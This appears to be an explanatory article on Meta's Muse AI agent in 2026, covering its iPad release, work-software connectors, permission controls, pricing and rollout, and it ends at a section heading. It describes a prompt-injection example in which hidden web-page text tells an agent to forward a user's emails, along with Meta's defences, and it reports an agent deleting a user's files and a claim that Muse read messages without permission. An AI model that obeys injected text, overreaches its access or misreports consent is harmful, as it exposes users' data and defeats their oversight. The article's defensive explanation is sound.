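# Meta's Muse AI agent on the iPad: the October 2026 release, its work-software connectors, blocking by websites and the wait in Europe

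## What Muse is and what Meta released in October 2026

On 7 October 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released its personal AI agent, Muse, for the iPad. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks in other software and on websites, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Muse reads and writes email, fills in forms, books travel and buys things for its user. It had been available in the United States on iPhones, Android phones and the web since 8 September. *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports more than five million downloads by 1 October. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US downloads alone had passed ten million by 18 October (EconoTimes, *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads*, 2026).

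The iPad version came with new connectors, which are authorised links that let Muse read from or act in other services. Many of the October additions connect to work software, such as Asana for projects, Dropbox for files and QuickBooks for accounts. In the release notes, which Hall reproduced in *Meta launches Muse for iPad following weeks as the top iPhone app* (2026), Meta pitched the update to small business owners, offering help with marketing content, client pitches and product pages. When Meta launched the agent a month earlier, its examples came from private life: a dinner party, a car for sale and a bill to reduce. *Meta's Muse is now on the iPad App Store. Leave it there* (2026), published by the Apple news site AppleInsider, advised readers not to download the iPad app.

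### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot asked about a film replies with a few showing times and perhaps a link. The user still has to open the cinema's website, choose seats, enter a name and card number and press the button. An agent takes over those steps. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada* (Blake, 2026) reproduces a picture of Muse doing this. The user and the agent exchange messages about a 7:30 pm showing, and a seating map appears in the chat with a button that opens the browser. Muse can then fill in the booking form, but it should stop before it pays. Meta promises in its launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, that the agent will check with the user, through an approval request, before sensitive actions such as making a purchase or sending an email.

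Agents also work for longer than chatbots, which stop once they have replied. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and it comes back to them when something has changed or it needs approval. People can therefore give it jobs that last for days or weeks, such as getting a better price for a car or adjusting a training plan as their circumstances change. It also remembers what users tell it and makes suggestions they did not ask for. For example, Meta says Muse can turn a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a shopping list. In a promotional image in The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, the agent brings up Halloween and offers to order costumes.

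Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so it can keep working while the user's phone is in a pocket. A virtual machine is a computer that exists as software. One physical server can host many of them, each with its own operating system, files and programs, and each separate from the others. Meta gives every user one, called Muse Secure VM, which holds a web browser, the user's data and the credentials for connected services. Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* that the user can see the browser at work. The phone app, the iPad app and the website all give access to the same virtual machine.

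From that machine, Muse can reach other services through connectors or its browser. With a connector, the service passes data directly to the agent, within the permissions the user grants and can later withdraw. For email, the user decides whether Muse may only read messages or may also send them. Where no connector exists, Muse opens the website in its browser and clicks and types much as a person would. The browser reaches far more of the web but is less dependable, because a website's owner may never have agreed to admit an agent and may block it.

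All this access makes Muse a target for prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text on a web page or in an email, worded so that an agent will take it as an instruction. If Muse is comparing hotels, for example, one hotel's page might contain white text on a white background that tells any AI assistant to forward the user's latest emails to an outside address. A human visitor wouldn't see the text, but the AI model receives it in the same stream as the user's request and has no fully reliable way to tell the two apart. A chatbot without access to anything else would at worst give a bad answer, but an agent with a connected mailbox could send the emails. Meta has placed a separate program, Sentinel, between Muse and the internet. It checks whatever Muse tries to send out, and allows it, blocks it or asks the user.

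Hall names Grok Bot (from SpaceXAI), ChatGPT Dots (from OpenAI) and OpenClaw among Muse's competitors. Meta launched Muse as "The World's First Personal AI Agent Built for Everyone". The claim to be first depends on the words "for Everyone", since Blake describes Muse as essentially Meta's version of Grok Bot. Meta uses those words to mean that the agent needs no technical knowledge and is free for most uses. Heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month, according to Axios.

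### One name for an agent and a family of models

Meta uses the name Muse for two things. On its own, Muse means the agent, which people open in an app or at muse.ai. Muse is also the family name of Meta's recent AI models, the trained systems that interpret a request and produce the next sentence or action. Each model also has a second name (Spark, Glimmer or Wonder). The agent needs a model to run, but software developers can also use the models without the agent in their own products.

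The overlap in names has led to some loose wording. In *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026), Schenck distinguishes the new product from Spark and Glimmer by calling it "just straight-up Muse", but the summary above the article describes it as a model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes Glimmer as a smaller model "distilled from Muse", meaning that Meta trained it to reproduce the abilities of a larger one. "Muse" here cannot mean the agent, which came out a month later.

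Muse Spark came first, on 8 April 2026. It was the first release from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division set up the year before, and was a break from Llama, Meta's earlier family of open models. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Llama had met with a middling reception, and that Meta kept Spark proprietary while Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, promised new open models later. Meta released one of these, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August. It has 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which makes it small enough to run on people's own hardware, and its licence lets anyone use and modify it. Someone who wants a personal assistant without sending data to Meta could build one on Glimmer, though it would not be Meta's Muse agent.

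Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October, five days after the iPad release, along with a stronger version called Muse Wonder Full. Nusca (2026), in *What Muse Wonder and frontier AI means for Meta*, described both as bigger and smarter than Spark, and by extension slower. Two of the abilities Meta advertises are directly relevant to an agent's work. Meta uses "Active Memory" to mean carrying details about a user between conversations and retrieving them when they become relevant. It uses "Active Focus" to mean persisting with a difficult task by trying other approaches when the first one fails, while still checking in before important actions.

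At launch the agent ran on Muse Spark. Meta's announcement doesn't give the version, but it was most likely Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had released six days earlier, on 2 September. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said then that the improvements would help with personal agents that can work around the clock, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*.

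Spark is probably still the model that most people use. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta wrote that Wonder would "soon power experiences in Muse", starting with subscribers, and that it would later use Wonder to develop specialised models for everyone on the service. On 8 December, Faisal's *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (2026) still described the agent as running on Spark. It is unclear whether paying subscribers had moved to Wonder by then. A high test score for Wonder is therefore little guide to the agent that a free user has on an iPad.

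### From "personal superintelligence" to a product

Axios described Muse as long in development, and Meta's public statements pointed towards an agent from the spring of 2026 onwards. When Meta Superintelligence Labs released Spark in April, it said its purpose was to deliver "personal superintelligence for everyone". Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task, and Meta adds "personal" to describe AI that works for an individual and their goals. The practical aim became clearer with the next version, when *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* highlighted the model's performance on personal tasks that require planning across outside apps and services, which is what an agent has to do.

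Zuckerberg then made the case publicly in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece, "The AI Future Is for Everyone", on 28 July and an essay of some 6,500 words in Meta's newsroom on 10 August. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, highlighted the domestic scenes. Zuckerberg described an agent that monitors his sleep, watches him train and comments on his form, and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter, ordering the ingredients and making suggestions while they work. He proposed Meta's smart glasses as one way to talk to it.

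Sherry Turkle, who founded MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, objected to the premise. She told Osmonbekov that most people are struggling to find more time with their children and do not want to hand that time to a machine. Trust was also a difficulty. Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising, was asking for sleep data and footage from the home while the US Federal Trade Commission was examining how it and six other companies protect children who use chatbots as companions. Meta's finances were also under strain. Two days after the July article, it reported that its quarterly free cash flow had fallen by 91 per cent, to $784 million.

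The product Meta released on 8 September did less than the essay described. Users had a text conversation with an agent that could use a browser. It could order ingredients, but it could not watch someone lift weights because support for the glasses was still to come. In August, Osmonbekov had also contrasted Meta's focus on the home with the office work for which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were building agents. With the connectors released on 7 October, Meta also began to compete for some of that office work, starting with small firms.

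### Releases from September to December 2026

On Friday 18 September Zuckerberg announced Muse for Mac in a post on X. Qureshi (2026), in *Meta Launches Muse on macOS to Take on Apple Intelligence*, reported that people had to join a waiting list, that the list accepted only US addresses, and that Canadians could get round this by disguising their location. The waiting list opened that day, so some Americans will have received the app later. Unlike the phone app, the Mac version can work with files, notes and calendars on the user's own computer, with the user's permission. Muse reached Canada later the same day, ten days after the US launch. Meta announced the Canadian release on X at 3:12 pm Pacific time and directed Canadians to its website for the download.

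Muse reached Europe last. In *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*, Levytam (2026) reported its British release on 24 November, on phones, the web and WhatsApp, with support for local retailers and travel services. Muse became available to adults in the European Union on 7 December, three months after Americans first got it. *Meet Muse* (2026), which Meta published that day, suggests that users might book a ski weekend in the French Alps or look for handmade gifts at Berlin's Christmas markets. The glasses are due in the coming months.

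| Date in 2026 | Release | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | iPhone, Android and web, in the United States | Blake |
| 18 September | Mac, through a waiting list for US addresses | Qureshi |
| 18 September | Canada | Blake |
| 7 October | iPad, with new connectors to work software | Hall |
| 24 November | United Kingdom | Levytam |
| 7 December | European Union | Meta |

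## How Muse carries out a task and when it asks permission

Suppose a freelance designer has connected her email and calendar to Muse. A client emails her asking to discuss a quote, and she tells Muse to reply and book a call for next week. Muse can read the client's message, find free times in her calendar and draft an answer without her. It should ask for her approval before it sends the answer.

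Meta published a long technical account of the system, *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), on the day it launched the agent. Sheasha, a software engineer and vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote that staff had been using Muse since early 2026. They gave it their inboxes and calendars and let it run unattended, "which didn't always work out as planned". Sheasha expects Muse to keep making mistakes. The design is meant to make them less frequent and limit the damage they do.

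### From a message to a plan

The designer types her request in ordinary words, in the Muse app or in WhatsApp. Bell (2026), in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, found after a few days of testing that there was very little to learn. The app connects over a secure link to the designer's Muse Secure VM, the virtual computer in Meta's cloud where her agent runs and does most of the work. This computer persists between tasks, so a file Muse saved there last week is still available today. Reece (2026), in *Muse's mission*, noted that Meta had been praised for giving everyone an 8 GB server, and pointed out that OpenAI's ChatGPT Work comes with one too, though hardly anyone knows about it.

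On the virtual computer, the harness, which is the conventional software around an AI model, receives the request. It sends the model the request and any information needed to handle it, and the model replies with a next step, such as searching the mailbox for the client's name. The harness carries out that step and sends back the result, and the model chooses another step. This continues until the task is finished or something stops it.

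The model does not run on the designer's virtual computer, so some of her data has to leave that computer. To answer the client's email, for instance, Muse has to send the model the email's text. Sheasha wrote that Muse sends out limited data for this purpose and for telemetry (technical information about how the system is working). A separate safety service checks what goes to the model and what comes back for dangerous uses of the AI and attempts at prompt injection. It does this with its own models and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories).

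For the designer's request, the plan might be to find the client's latest message, check the calendar, suggest three times for the call, wait for an answer and add the call to the calendar. For a bigger job, Muse could start several subagents, which are additional agents that work on different parts at once. Meta trained the model to coordinate them, to use tools it had not seen before and to keep following instructions through a long task. Users can see both planned and completed actions in Muse's audit trail.

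### Work on the virtual computer

Muse reads the client's message and the designer's calendar through connectors. For each connector, Meta wrote detailed instructions, called a skill, on how the model can get the most out of that service. If Meta has not built a connector for a service, Muse can write one, as long as the service offers a way for other programs to communicate with it. Otherwise, Muse uses the browser. If the client's email linked to a page for choosing a meeting time, for example, Muse could open the page and fill in the form.

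Searching old messages can be useful even if Muse sends nothing. One user on the forum Hacker News asked Muse to sort out a booking problem with the airline SAS. Muse went through all the emails from SAS and found the ones confirming that the airline had reimbursed the user's food costs. The user said they would not otherwise have found time to deal with it. eesel, a company that sells AI agents for customer support, recounts the story in its product explainer *What is Meta Muse?* (2026).

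The client's email and the meeting page both come from outside, so either could contain a prompt injection. Meta's chief technology officer, whom eesel quotes, described four layers of defence:

- Meta trained the model to recognise and resist such instructions.
- The harness marks any text that comes from an untrusted source.
- Conventional code, which applies fixed rules, checks the result.
- A group of classifiers runs where the agent cannot reach them.

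In case these defences fail, Meta also divided each virtual computer into two parts, so that an attacker who gained control of the agent would not control the whole machine. The agent, its files and its tools are in a closed compartment that Meta calls the runtime cell, while the stored credentials and the programs that check the agent are outside it. Muse can have full administrator rights inside the cell, which lets it install software and write its own tools, but it does not have those rights outside the cell.

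Meta has also removed some of the powers an administrator would normally have. For example, software in the cell cannot reconfigure the machine's network connections, which might otherwise let it send data out unchecked. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) describes a flaw in the separation that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual computer.

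### Sentinel's check

Muse can only propose to send the finished reply, and Sentinel decides whether to allow that, block it or ask the designer. Sentinel has the same authority over every action Muse takes through a connector and every network request that leaves the virtual computer.

Muse should be able to do much of the designer's task without asking her. She has already given it permission to read her calendar, and Axios reported that previously authorised actions can proceed if the risk is low. It should stop before sending the email, though, because Mathrubhumi (2026) lists emails, online purchases and money transfers as actions at which Sentinel halts the agent.

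Sentinel also checks what data a request has touched. According to eesel, software in the core of the operating system tracks this, and a request that has touched private data loses any automatic permission. For example, Muse might be free to look up a train timetable without asking, but if its request to the timetable site had drawn on the designer's mailbox, Sentinel would ask her first. The rule is a response to prompt injections that try to extract private data.

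Meta explained the reasoning behind such limits before it released Muse, in a guideline called the Agents Rule of Two. Under the rule, an agent working without supervision should do no more than two of three things in the same session: process text from untrusted sources, use private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. Meta drew partly on the security researcher Simon Willison, who calls a similar combination the "lethal trifecta". The designer's task involves all three, since Muse reads a stranger's text, has access to her mailbox and sends a message. Someone or something reliable must therefore check the agent's work, which is why Muse asks her to approve the email.

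### Why the approval request bypasses the model

When Sentinel requires the designer's permission, the work stops and a request appears in the app, separate from her conversation with Muse. Her answer goes straight to Sentinel.

With Meta's arrangement, nothing the model writes in the conversation can count as the user's consent. It would have been simpler to let Muse ask in the chat whether to send the reply and continue once she typed "yes", but the system would then have to rely on the model to report her answer correctly. If the model had followed a prompt injection in the client's email, it could report that she had agreed when she had not.

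The designer still has to read the request, because her approval may be the last chance to catch a mistake. If Muse misreads the quote and writes a price of €400 in the reply instead of €4,000, Sentinel may find nothing suspicious, since the email is going to the right person and she asked for it.

Once she approves the email, Muse sends it and waits for the client to choose a time. The permissions she has given Muse for her calendar determine whether it asks again before adding the call. Meta promises a complete audit trail, so she should be able to check afterwards what Muse sent and which appointment it made. The trail can help her find mistakes and notice if Muse has more access than it needs. But it can't undo a sent email, so it doesn't replace checking such actions beforehand.

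Another Hacker News commenter, who said they were no fan of Meta, called Muse "impressively transparent" after finding that they could open its system files in the app, including written instructions that the harness uses. The commenter found it easier to see how Muse worked than to see how Claude or ChatGPT worked. This is likely to matter more to programmers than to the general public, Meta's intended audience.

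### How Muse uses passwords without seeing them

To send the reply, Muse has to use the designer's email account, but neither the agent nor the model has access to her credentials. When she connects the account, the credentials go into secure storage outside the runtime cell, and the agent works with placeholders called surrogate tokens. In a system like this, the agent puts the placeholder in its request, and software on the protected side of the machine replaces it with the real credential as the request goes out.

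Meta says the same protection covers passwords that people type into Muse's browser themselves. This is important for websites without a connector, where people have to sign in themselves. At launch Meta also promised support for 1Password, a password manager, so that Muse could use logins people had already saved. Muse also pays with a temporary card number and does not see the user's own.

Muse does not have the user's password, so an attacker cannot trick Muse into revealing it. The password also stays out of the conversation and the data sent to the model. But Muse can still misuse the account, for example by sending the wrong email if it has permission to send email. Preventing this depends on Sentinel and the permissions the user has chosen.

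### Choosing what Muse may do

Muse becomes more useful with each service a person connects. The technology site SiliconANGLE mentions email, calendars, finances, health and fitness, and smart homes, and notes that Meta is asking for far more information than it can get through Facebook or Instagram. Users therefore have to decide which services to connect and how much access to give.

GeekRadar's *Meta's Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026) distinguishes three controls. Users choose what Muse can read, whether Meta may use their conversations to improve its models, and whether to approve a particular email or purchase. These choices are separate, so opting out of training does not reduce what Muse can read in a user's mailbox, and giving it access to the mailbox does not approve any email. At launch, Axios reported that Meta could use people's queries unless they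 turned this off.

Within a connected service, the user mainly chooses whether Muse can only read or also act. With read access to the designer's email, Muse can find the client's message and draft a reply for her to send. If she also lets it send email, it can send the reply once she approves. Read access alone is safer but still carries risk, because Muse will see private messages and any malicious text among them.

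Users can also limit a permission to a task, a service, a transaction or a period of time, Axios reported. The examples below show what each limit could mean for the designer.

| Permission limited by | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Muse may change her calendar while it arranges this call, but not afterwards |
| Service | Muse may read her calendar but not her stored files |
| Transaction | Muse may buy one particular train ticket |
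| Period | Muse may read her mailbox until Friday |

It is unclear how far permission given in advance can replace later approval requests. Meta lets people authorise Muse to send email on their behalf, but also promises that Muse will check with them before sending a message. Muse probably needs the advance permission to propose an email at all, and then needs approval for each message.

On a Mac, the operating system adds its own controls. Before Muse can read someone's text messages, the person must give it full disk access, a macOS permission that lets an app open most of the files on the computer. They must confirm this in the Mac's settings, and Muse then restarts. Only then can they choose how much access Muse gets to the Messages app. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said that even a bug in Muse could not bypass these protections.

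Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine *Inc.*, disputes that account, reporting that Muse read his messages while full disk access was off. *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, covers both his claim and Meta's denial that Muse can read messages without the user's permission. If Aten is right about the setting, users cannot fully rely on what the permission screen shows.

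### Memory, suggestions and work in the background

Muse keeps details from earlier conversations, even if the user mentioned them only once. A week after the call, the designer could ask it to draft a contract for the same client without repeating the client's name or the agreed price. In Meta's example, Muse remembers friends' dietary restrictions and takes them into account before sending dinner party invitations.

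Users can tell Muse to forget specific things it has learned, which helps when a detail is wrong, out of date or too personal. But if Muse learned about an illness from an email, the email stays in the mailbox, and Muse could come across it again as long as it has access. Someone who wants to keep a subject away from the agent may therefore need to delete the original message or withdraw access to the account.

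Memory also allows Muse to make unprompted suggestions. If the client has not replied to the quote, Muse might offer to write a reminder, but it would still need the user's approval to send it. The benefit depends on how well Muse identifies what is relevant, which may improve if Meta brings Muse Wonder, with its Active Memory, to more users.

Muse can also run jobs on a schedule while the app is closed, such as checking every morning whether the client has answered. Approval requests can slow this work down considerably. If Muse is ready to send the proposed times at midnight and the designer is asleep, the email will wait until she sees the request in the morning. By then she may have accepted another appointment, and Muse will have to check the calendar again. The delay is a minor inconvenience when arranging a call, but it could mean missing out on tickets that are selling fast. People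 who want Muse to finish tasks overnight have a reason to give it broader permissions in advance.

### The risk of approving by reflex

Asking permission more often does not necessarily make an agent safer. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action can start to do it reflexively, which undermines safety. If Muse asked the designer before opening her mailbox, before checking her calendar and before loading each web page, she might be tapping "approve" without reading by the time it asked about the email.

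The AI company Anthropic found that its own users approved roughly 93 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic's finding that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them is stronger evidence. In response, the company added a mode to its coding agent, Claude Code, that approves safer actions automatically. Muse's users may behave somewhat differently, since an email to a client in their own name is easier to judge than a line of code, but they probably include many people who have never supervised an agent.

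An agent that asks permission too rarely can also cause harm. Axios recalled that Summer Yue, a Meta employee, had reported that an OpenClaw agent deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email.

Muse's defaults are a compromise between these risks. Low-risk actions can go ahead once the user has authorised them, and Sentinel blocks some others outright, so neither kind adds requests. Muse asks mainly about actions with serious consequences, and eesel reports that it asks about every purchase. Someone who uses Muse for many personal errands could still see a lot of requests under the rule on private data, because such errands nearly always involve private information.

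Muse stays in its compartment and has no access to the real passwords, even if the designer approves requests without reading them. Anthropic has put most of its own engineering effort into this kind of containment, because a system that estimates whether an action is safe will sometimes be wrong. Containment doesn't prevent mistakes such as a wrong price in an email, though, so people still need to read some requests carefully. The designer might reasonably let Muse change her calendar without asking, since she can correct a wrong entry, but require her approval for every email.

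## Installing and using Muse on the iPad

Muse does the same work from an iPad as from a phone because both apps connect to the same virtual computer. Meta has not announced any task that requires a tablet. The iPad mainly gives people more room to read what Muse has written and to keep another app open beside it. *You Can Now Download Meta’s Muse AI for iPad in Canada* (Blake, 2026) quotes Meta advertising the iPad app for "when your phone feels too small and your laptop feels too far".

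### Age, country, account and iPadOS version

Users must be at least 18 and in a country where Muse operates. On 10 November, Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* (2026) listed four countries: the United States, Canada, Japan and Singapore. The United Kingdom and the European Union followed over the next four weeks. The iPhone and iPad versions share one App Store listing, so the iPad app is probably available wherever the iPhone app is.

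People elsewhere may have to wait. In November, Meta was still putting Indian users on a waiting list. Some had signed up through a VPN, a service that can make a device appear to be in another country, and reportedly kept their access after turning it off. But Meta's terms require users to be physically in a supported country, and Free Press Journal warned that Meta could suspend the Meta account linked to Muse. Anyone who uses that account for other Meta products could lose access to those too.

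Muse requires iPadOS 18.0 or later, Blake reported. Apple released that version in 2024 for every iPad Pro introduced since late 2018 and for other models introduced since 2019. Muse should complete tasks almost as quickly on an older iPad, because Meta's computers do nearly all the work. People whose iPad can't run iPadOS 18 could try muse.ai in a web browser.

### From download to first task

The App Store lists the app as "Muse from Meta". Meta's older assistant, Meta AI, has its own apps, so people need to check which one they are installing.

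After linking a Meta account, a new user can give the agent a name and an avatar and choose how it communicates. Hall (2026), in *Meta AI launches Muse personal agent, including apps for iPhone and Mac*, describes this as part of a wider trend of AI companies giving their agents characters to make them seem friendlier. Users can also adjust how proactive Muse is, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026). Someone who finds unprompted suggestions distracting can start with a low setting.

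New users can also enter an existing user's referral code, which Blake reports is worth a billion extra tokens, twice the weekly allowance of the $20 plan. Meta measures use of the agent in tokens.

People who already use Muse on a phone should have less to set up on the iPad. Their connected accounts, saved files and stored credentials are on the virtual computer, so these should be available when they sign in with the same account.

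A user can try Muse before connecting any accounts. For example, they could ask it to find three hotels near a station, compare their cancellation terms and put the results in a table. This shows how the browser works. If the results are good, the user can connect email or a calendar when a task needs it, starting with read access.

### The tablet layout and multitasking

Version 10.0 gave Muse a native tablet interface, meaning one laid out for the larger screen, as Levytam (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse Comes to iPad With Business App Connectors*. Before this release, iPad owners could use the website or, as with most iPhone apps, run the phone version in a phone-shaped window.

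The iPad's larger screen is particularly useful for viewing what Muse makes. TechRepublic reported that Muse can create documents, PDFs, web pages and what Meta calls Artifacts, which are small interactive tools such as a spending tracker or a study guide. A spending tracker with a column for each month is hard to read on a phone. The larger screen also helps when Muse shows the user a web page to check, such as a cinema's seating map.

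Most of the other new features in version 10.0 do not require an iPad, and a phone user who installs the update can connect the same work software. Three of the four points in the release notes that Hall reproduced are about connectors and help for small businesses, and only the last mentions the iPad.

The release notes do not mention multitasking either. iPadOS provides the tools for placing apps side by side. In iPadOS 18, Split View divides the screen between two apps, and Slide Over floats one app above the rest. From iPadOS 26, people can also open several apps in resizable windows. An app has to support these arrangements, as most native iPad apps do, but Meta has not advertised this for Muse. Someone who wants the app mainly for side-by-side work should first check that it is readable in half the screen.

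Muse cannot read a document that is open in a window next to it, because iPadOS keeps apps separate. The user has to paste the text into the conversation or give Muse access to where the document is stored, for instance through the Dropbox connector.

### An example: checking a quote against a brief

Suppose the freelance designer from the previous section receives a four-page brief from her client for five illustrations, with two rounds of revisions and delivery by 30 November. She opens the brief on the left of her iPad and Muse on the right, pastes the relevant page into Muse and asks it to write a €4,000 quote covering everything the client wants.

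Muse drafts the email, and she compares it with the brief line by line. The price, the number of illustrations and the date are right, but Muse has offered three rounds of revisions, so she tells it to change this to two. Muse shows the approval request before it sends the email, and she can check the final text with the brief still in view.

She could do all this on a phone, but an ordinary iPhone shows one app at a time. She would have to remember the details from the brief, switch to Muse and switch back whenever she was unsure. With four details to check, some people would approve the email from memory. Sentinel would be unlikely to detect the extra round of revisions, just as it might miss a wrong price, so she has to catch the mistake herself, which is easier on the iPad.

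The advantage is smaller for tasks with little to compare. If she asks Muse to move a dentist's appointment, the approval request contains a date and a time, which she can check just as well on her phone.

### Phone, iPad, Mac, web and WhatsApp

People can reach the agent in five main ways, and can use more than one. For example, the designer might give Muse a job on her phone while travelling and check the result on her iPad that evening.

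| Way of reaching Muse | Best suited to | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app | Short requests and quick approvals | Little room for documents or web pages |
| iPad app | Reading longer results and checking them against another app | No general access to messages, mail or notes stored on the iPad |
| Mac app | Tasks that involve files and apps on the computer | Requires a Mac and wider permissions |
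| muse.ai | Using Muse without installing an app | No direct access to the device's own apps |
| WhatsApp | Sending Muse a message as if to a friend | A chat window is a poor place to check a long document |

Meta's launch announcement does not explain whether all five show the same conversation, for example, whether messages sent in WhatsApp also appear in Muse's own app. Anything Muse has remembered should be available either way, because they all use the same agent. A user who can't find an earlier WhatsApp exchange on the iPad could ask Muse about it.

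More people may come to use Muse through WhatsApp. In November, Free Press Journal mentioned reports that Muse could soon replace Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp.

The Mac app differs most from the others because it can work with what is on the computer. *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that lists files, messages, calendar, notes and mail, all within the Mac's own apps. The user has to allow this, and text messages require full disk access.

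iPadOS has no equivalent of full disk access. An app can ask to see the user's calendar, contacts or photos, and it can open files that the user selects, but it has no general way into Apple's Messages, Mail or Notes apps. If the designer's client agreed to the €4,000 by text message, Muse might find that message on her Mac. On the iPad she would have to copy it into the conversation.

The difference is much smaller for email, because Muse reads a connected email account from the cloud whether the user is on an iPad, a phone or a Mac. The iPad's limits therefore matter mostly to people who keep important information in text messages, Apple's Notes app or files on their own computer. Those limits may suit people who would rather not give an agent access to such things.

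### The free tier and the paid plans

Muse is free up to a weekly limit. Meta expects most people to stay on the free tier, according to TechRepublic. Hall mentions the limit but gives no figure, so new users can only find out how much Muse will do for them by using it.

Meta sells two subscriptions, Power and Maximum, with much larger allowances. It measures the allowances in tokens, the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that an AI model reads and writes.

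| Plan | Price per month in the US | Weekly allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited |
| Power | $20 | 500 million tokens |
| Maximum | $100 | 3 billion tokens |

Maximum costs five times as much as Power and provides six times the allowance. Free Press Journal reported the token figures, and TechCrunch gave the same ones two days later, according to Owen (2026) in *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you*.

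An agent uses tokens quickly because, at each step of a task, the model has to read the request, the results so far and perhaps a whole web page. If Muse took 40 steps to compare some hotels and the model read 50,000 tokens at each step, the task would use two million tokens. If Meta counts all of them, Power's 500 million tokens a week would cover 250 such tasks, and Maximum would cover 1,500. Real tasks vary widely, and Owen points out that users usually can't tell in advance how many tokens one will use, so it makes sense to start on the free tier and move to Power only after reaching the limit more than once.

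US prices stayed the same from the September launch to at least mid-November, but since November paying users in the United States have also been able to have Muse phone US businesses for them. Alexandr Wang suggested using it to call cable companies, insurers and restaurants that don't take bookings online. This won't always work, because many businesses hang up when they realise the caller is an AI. It is unclear whether a call counts towards the weekly allowance, which could matter if Muse spends half an hour on hold.

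Subscribing through the iPad app may cost slightly more than subscribing elsewhere. Prices that appeared before any Indian launch were 1,799 rupees a month for Power and 8,999 for Maximum, and Free Press Journal reported that subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app store might be "marginally higher". Meta had not confirmed those prices, and the difference may not apply in other countries, but users can quickly compare the price in the app with the one on Meta's website.

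### Early opinions of the iPad version

There is little published testing of the iPad app. The most relevant favourable review is Bell's, but it appeared almost four weeks before the iPad version came out. Bell found Muse easy to learn, and that probably still holds because people give Muse instructions in the same way on every device. However, the review can't show how well the tablet layout works.

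The best-known unfavourable verdict on Muse is AppleInsider's advice not to install it. That advice is an opinion, not the result of testing the app on an iPad. Blake and Hall reported the release without reviewing the app.

Anyone with a supported iPad can test the layout without paying. A good test is to open Muse beside a long document, ask for a summary and check several details against the original. If the text is cramped or the user has to keep enlarging the window, the iPad app has little advantage over the phone for that kind of work.

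## Connecting Muse to work software

Meta had announced most of the October connectors on 29 September, eight days before the iPad app, under the name Muse for Small Business. *Meta gives small businesses an AI agent that knows their work* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Meta added business skills and connectors to the Muse that people already had, rather than creating a separate agent.

The release notes list eleven connectors. *Meta Muse for Small Business Automates Operations* (Foroudian, 2026) gives a longer list that adds Shopify for online shops, Stripe for payments, Slack for team messages, Box for files and HighLevel for sales and marketing. Owners can also connect their Facebook Pages and Instagram professional accounts.

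### What Muse can read and change

Meta does not appear to have published a list of what Muse can read and change in each service. The table below shows what these services generally let a connected app do if the user grants full access. Muse may be able to do less, so users should check the permission screen when they connect an account.

| Type | Connector | What a connected app could read | What it could change |
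|---|---|---|---|
| Projects and notes | Asana | Tasks, deadlines and comments | Create tasks, reassign them, move deadlines |
| | Notion | Pages and databases | Write and edit pages |
| | Granola | Meeting notes and transcripts | Probably little |
| Design and files | Canva | Designs and brand templates | Create and edit designs |
| | Figma | Design files and comments | Add diagrams and comments |
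| | Dropbox | Files and folders | Add, move and delete files |
| Code | GitHub | Code and bug reports | Propose changes to code, open and close bug reports |
| Accounts | QuickBooks | Sales, expenses and invoices | Create invoices, edit entries |
| Marketing | Klaviyo | Customer profiles, mailing lists, campaign results | Draft and send marketing emails |
| | Meta ad accounts | Ads, spending and results | Create campaigns, change budgets |
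| Meetings | Zoom | Schedules, recordings and summaries | Schedule and cancel meetings |

Other AI assistants already make some of these changes. Anthropic says in *Your favorite work tools are now interactive connectors inside Claude* (2026) that Claude can build and update project timelines in Asana and draw diagrams in Figma. Both tools therefore let outside assistants do more than read, though Meta may not have built the same features into Muse.

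Permission to read data is sometimes hard to separate from permission to change it. Intuit, which owns QuickBooks, has traditionally offered outside apps one accounting permission that covers both. A business owner who only wants Muse to look for unusual expenses might therefore have to give it permission to edit the books too, and rely on Muse's own settings and approval requests to prevent edits.

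Some mistakes are also easier to undo than others. The user can throw away a bad Canva draft, and Dropbox keeps deleted files for at least 30 days, but nobody can recall a Klaviyo email once it has gone out to customers.

Muse supports custom connectors for software that is not on the list. Cross (2026), in *Meta Muse for Small Business Links Shopify and Stripe*, reports that Meta also has a programme for other companies to build connectors for their own products. For example, a firm that makes booking software for hairdressers could let its customers' Muse agents see open appointments.

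### Making, narrowing and revoking a connection

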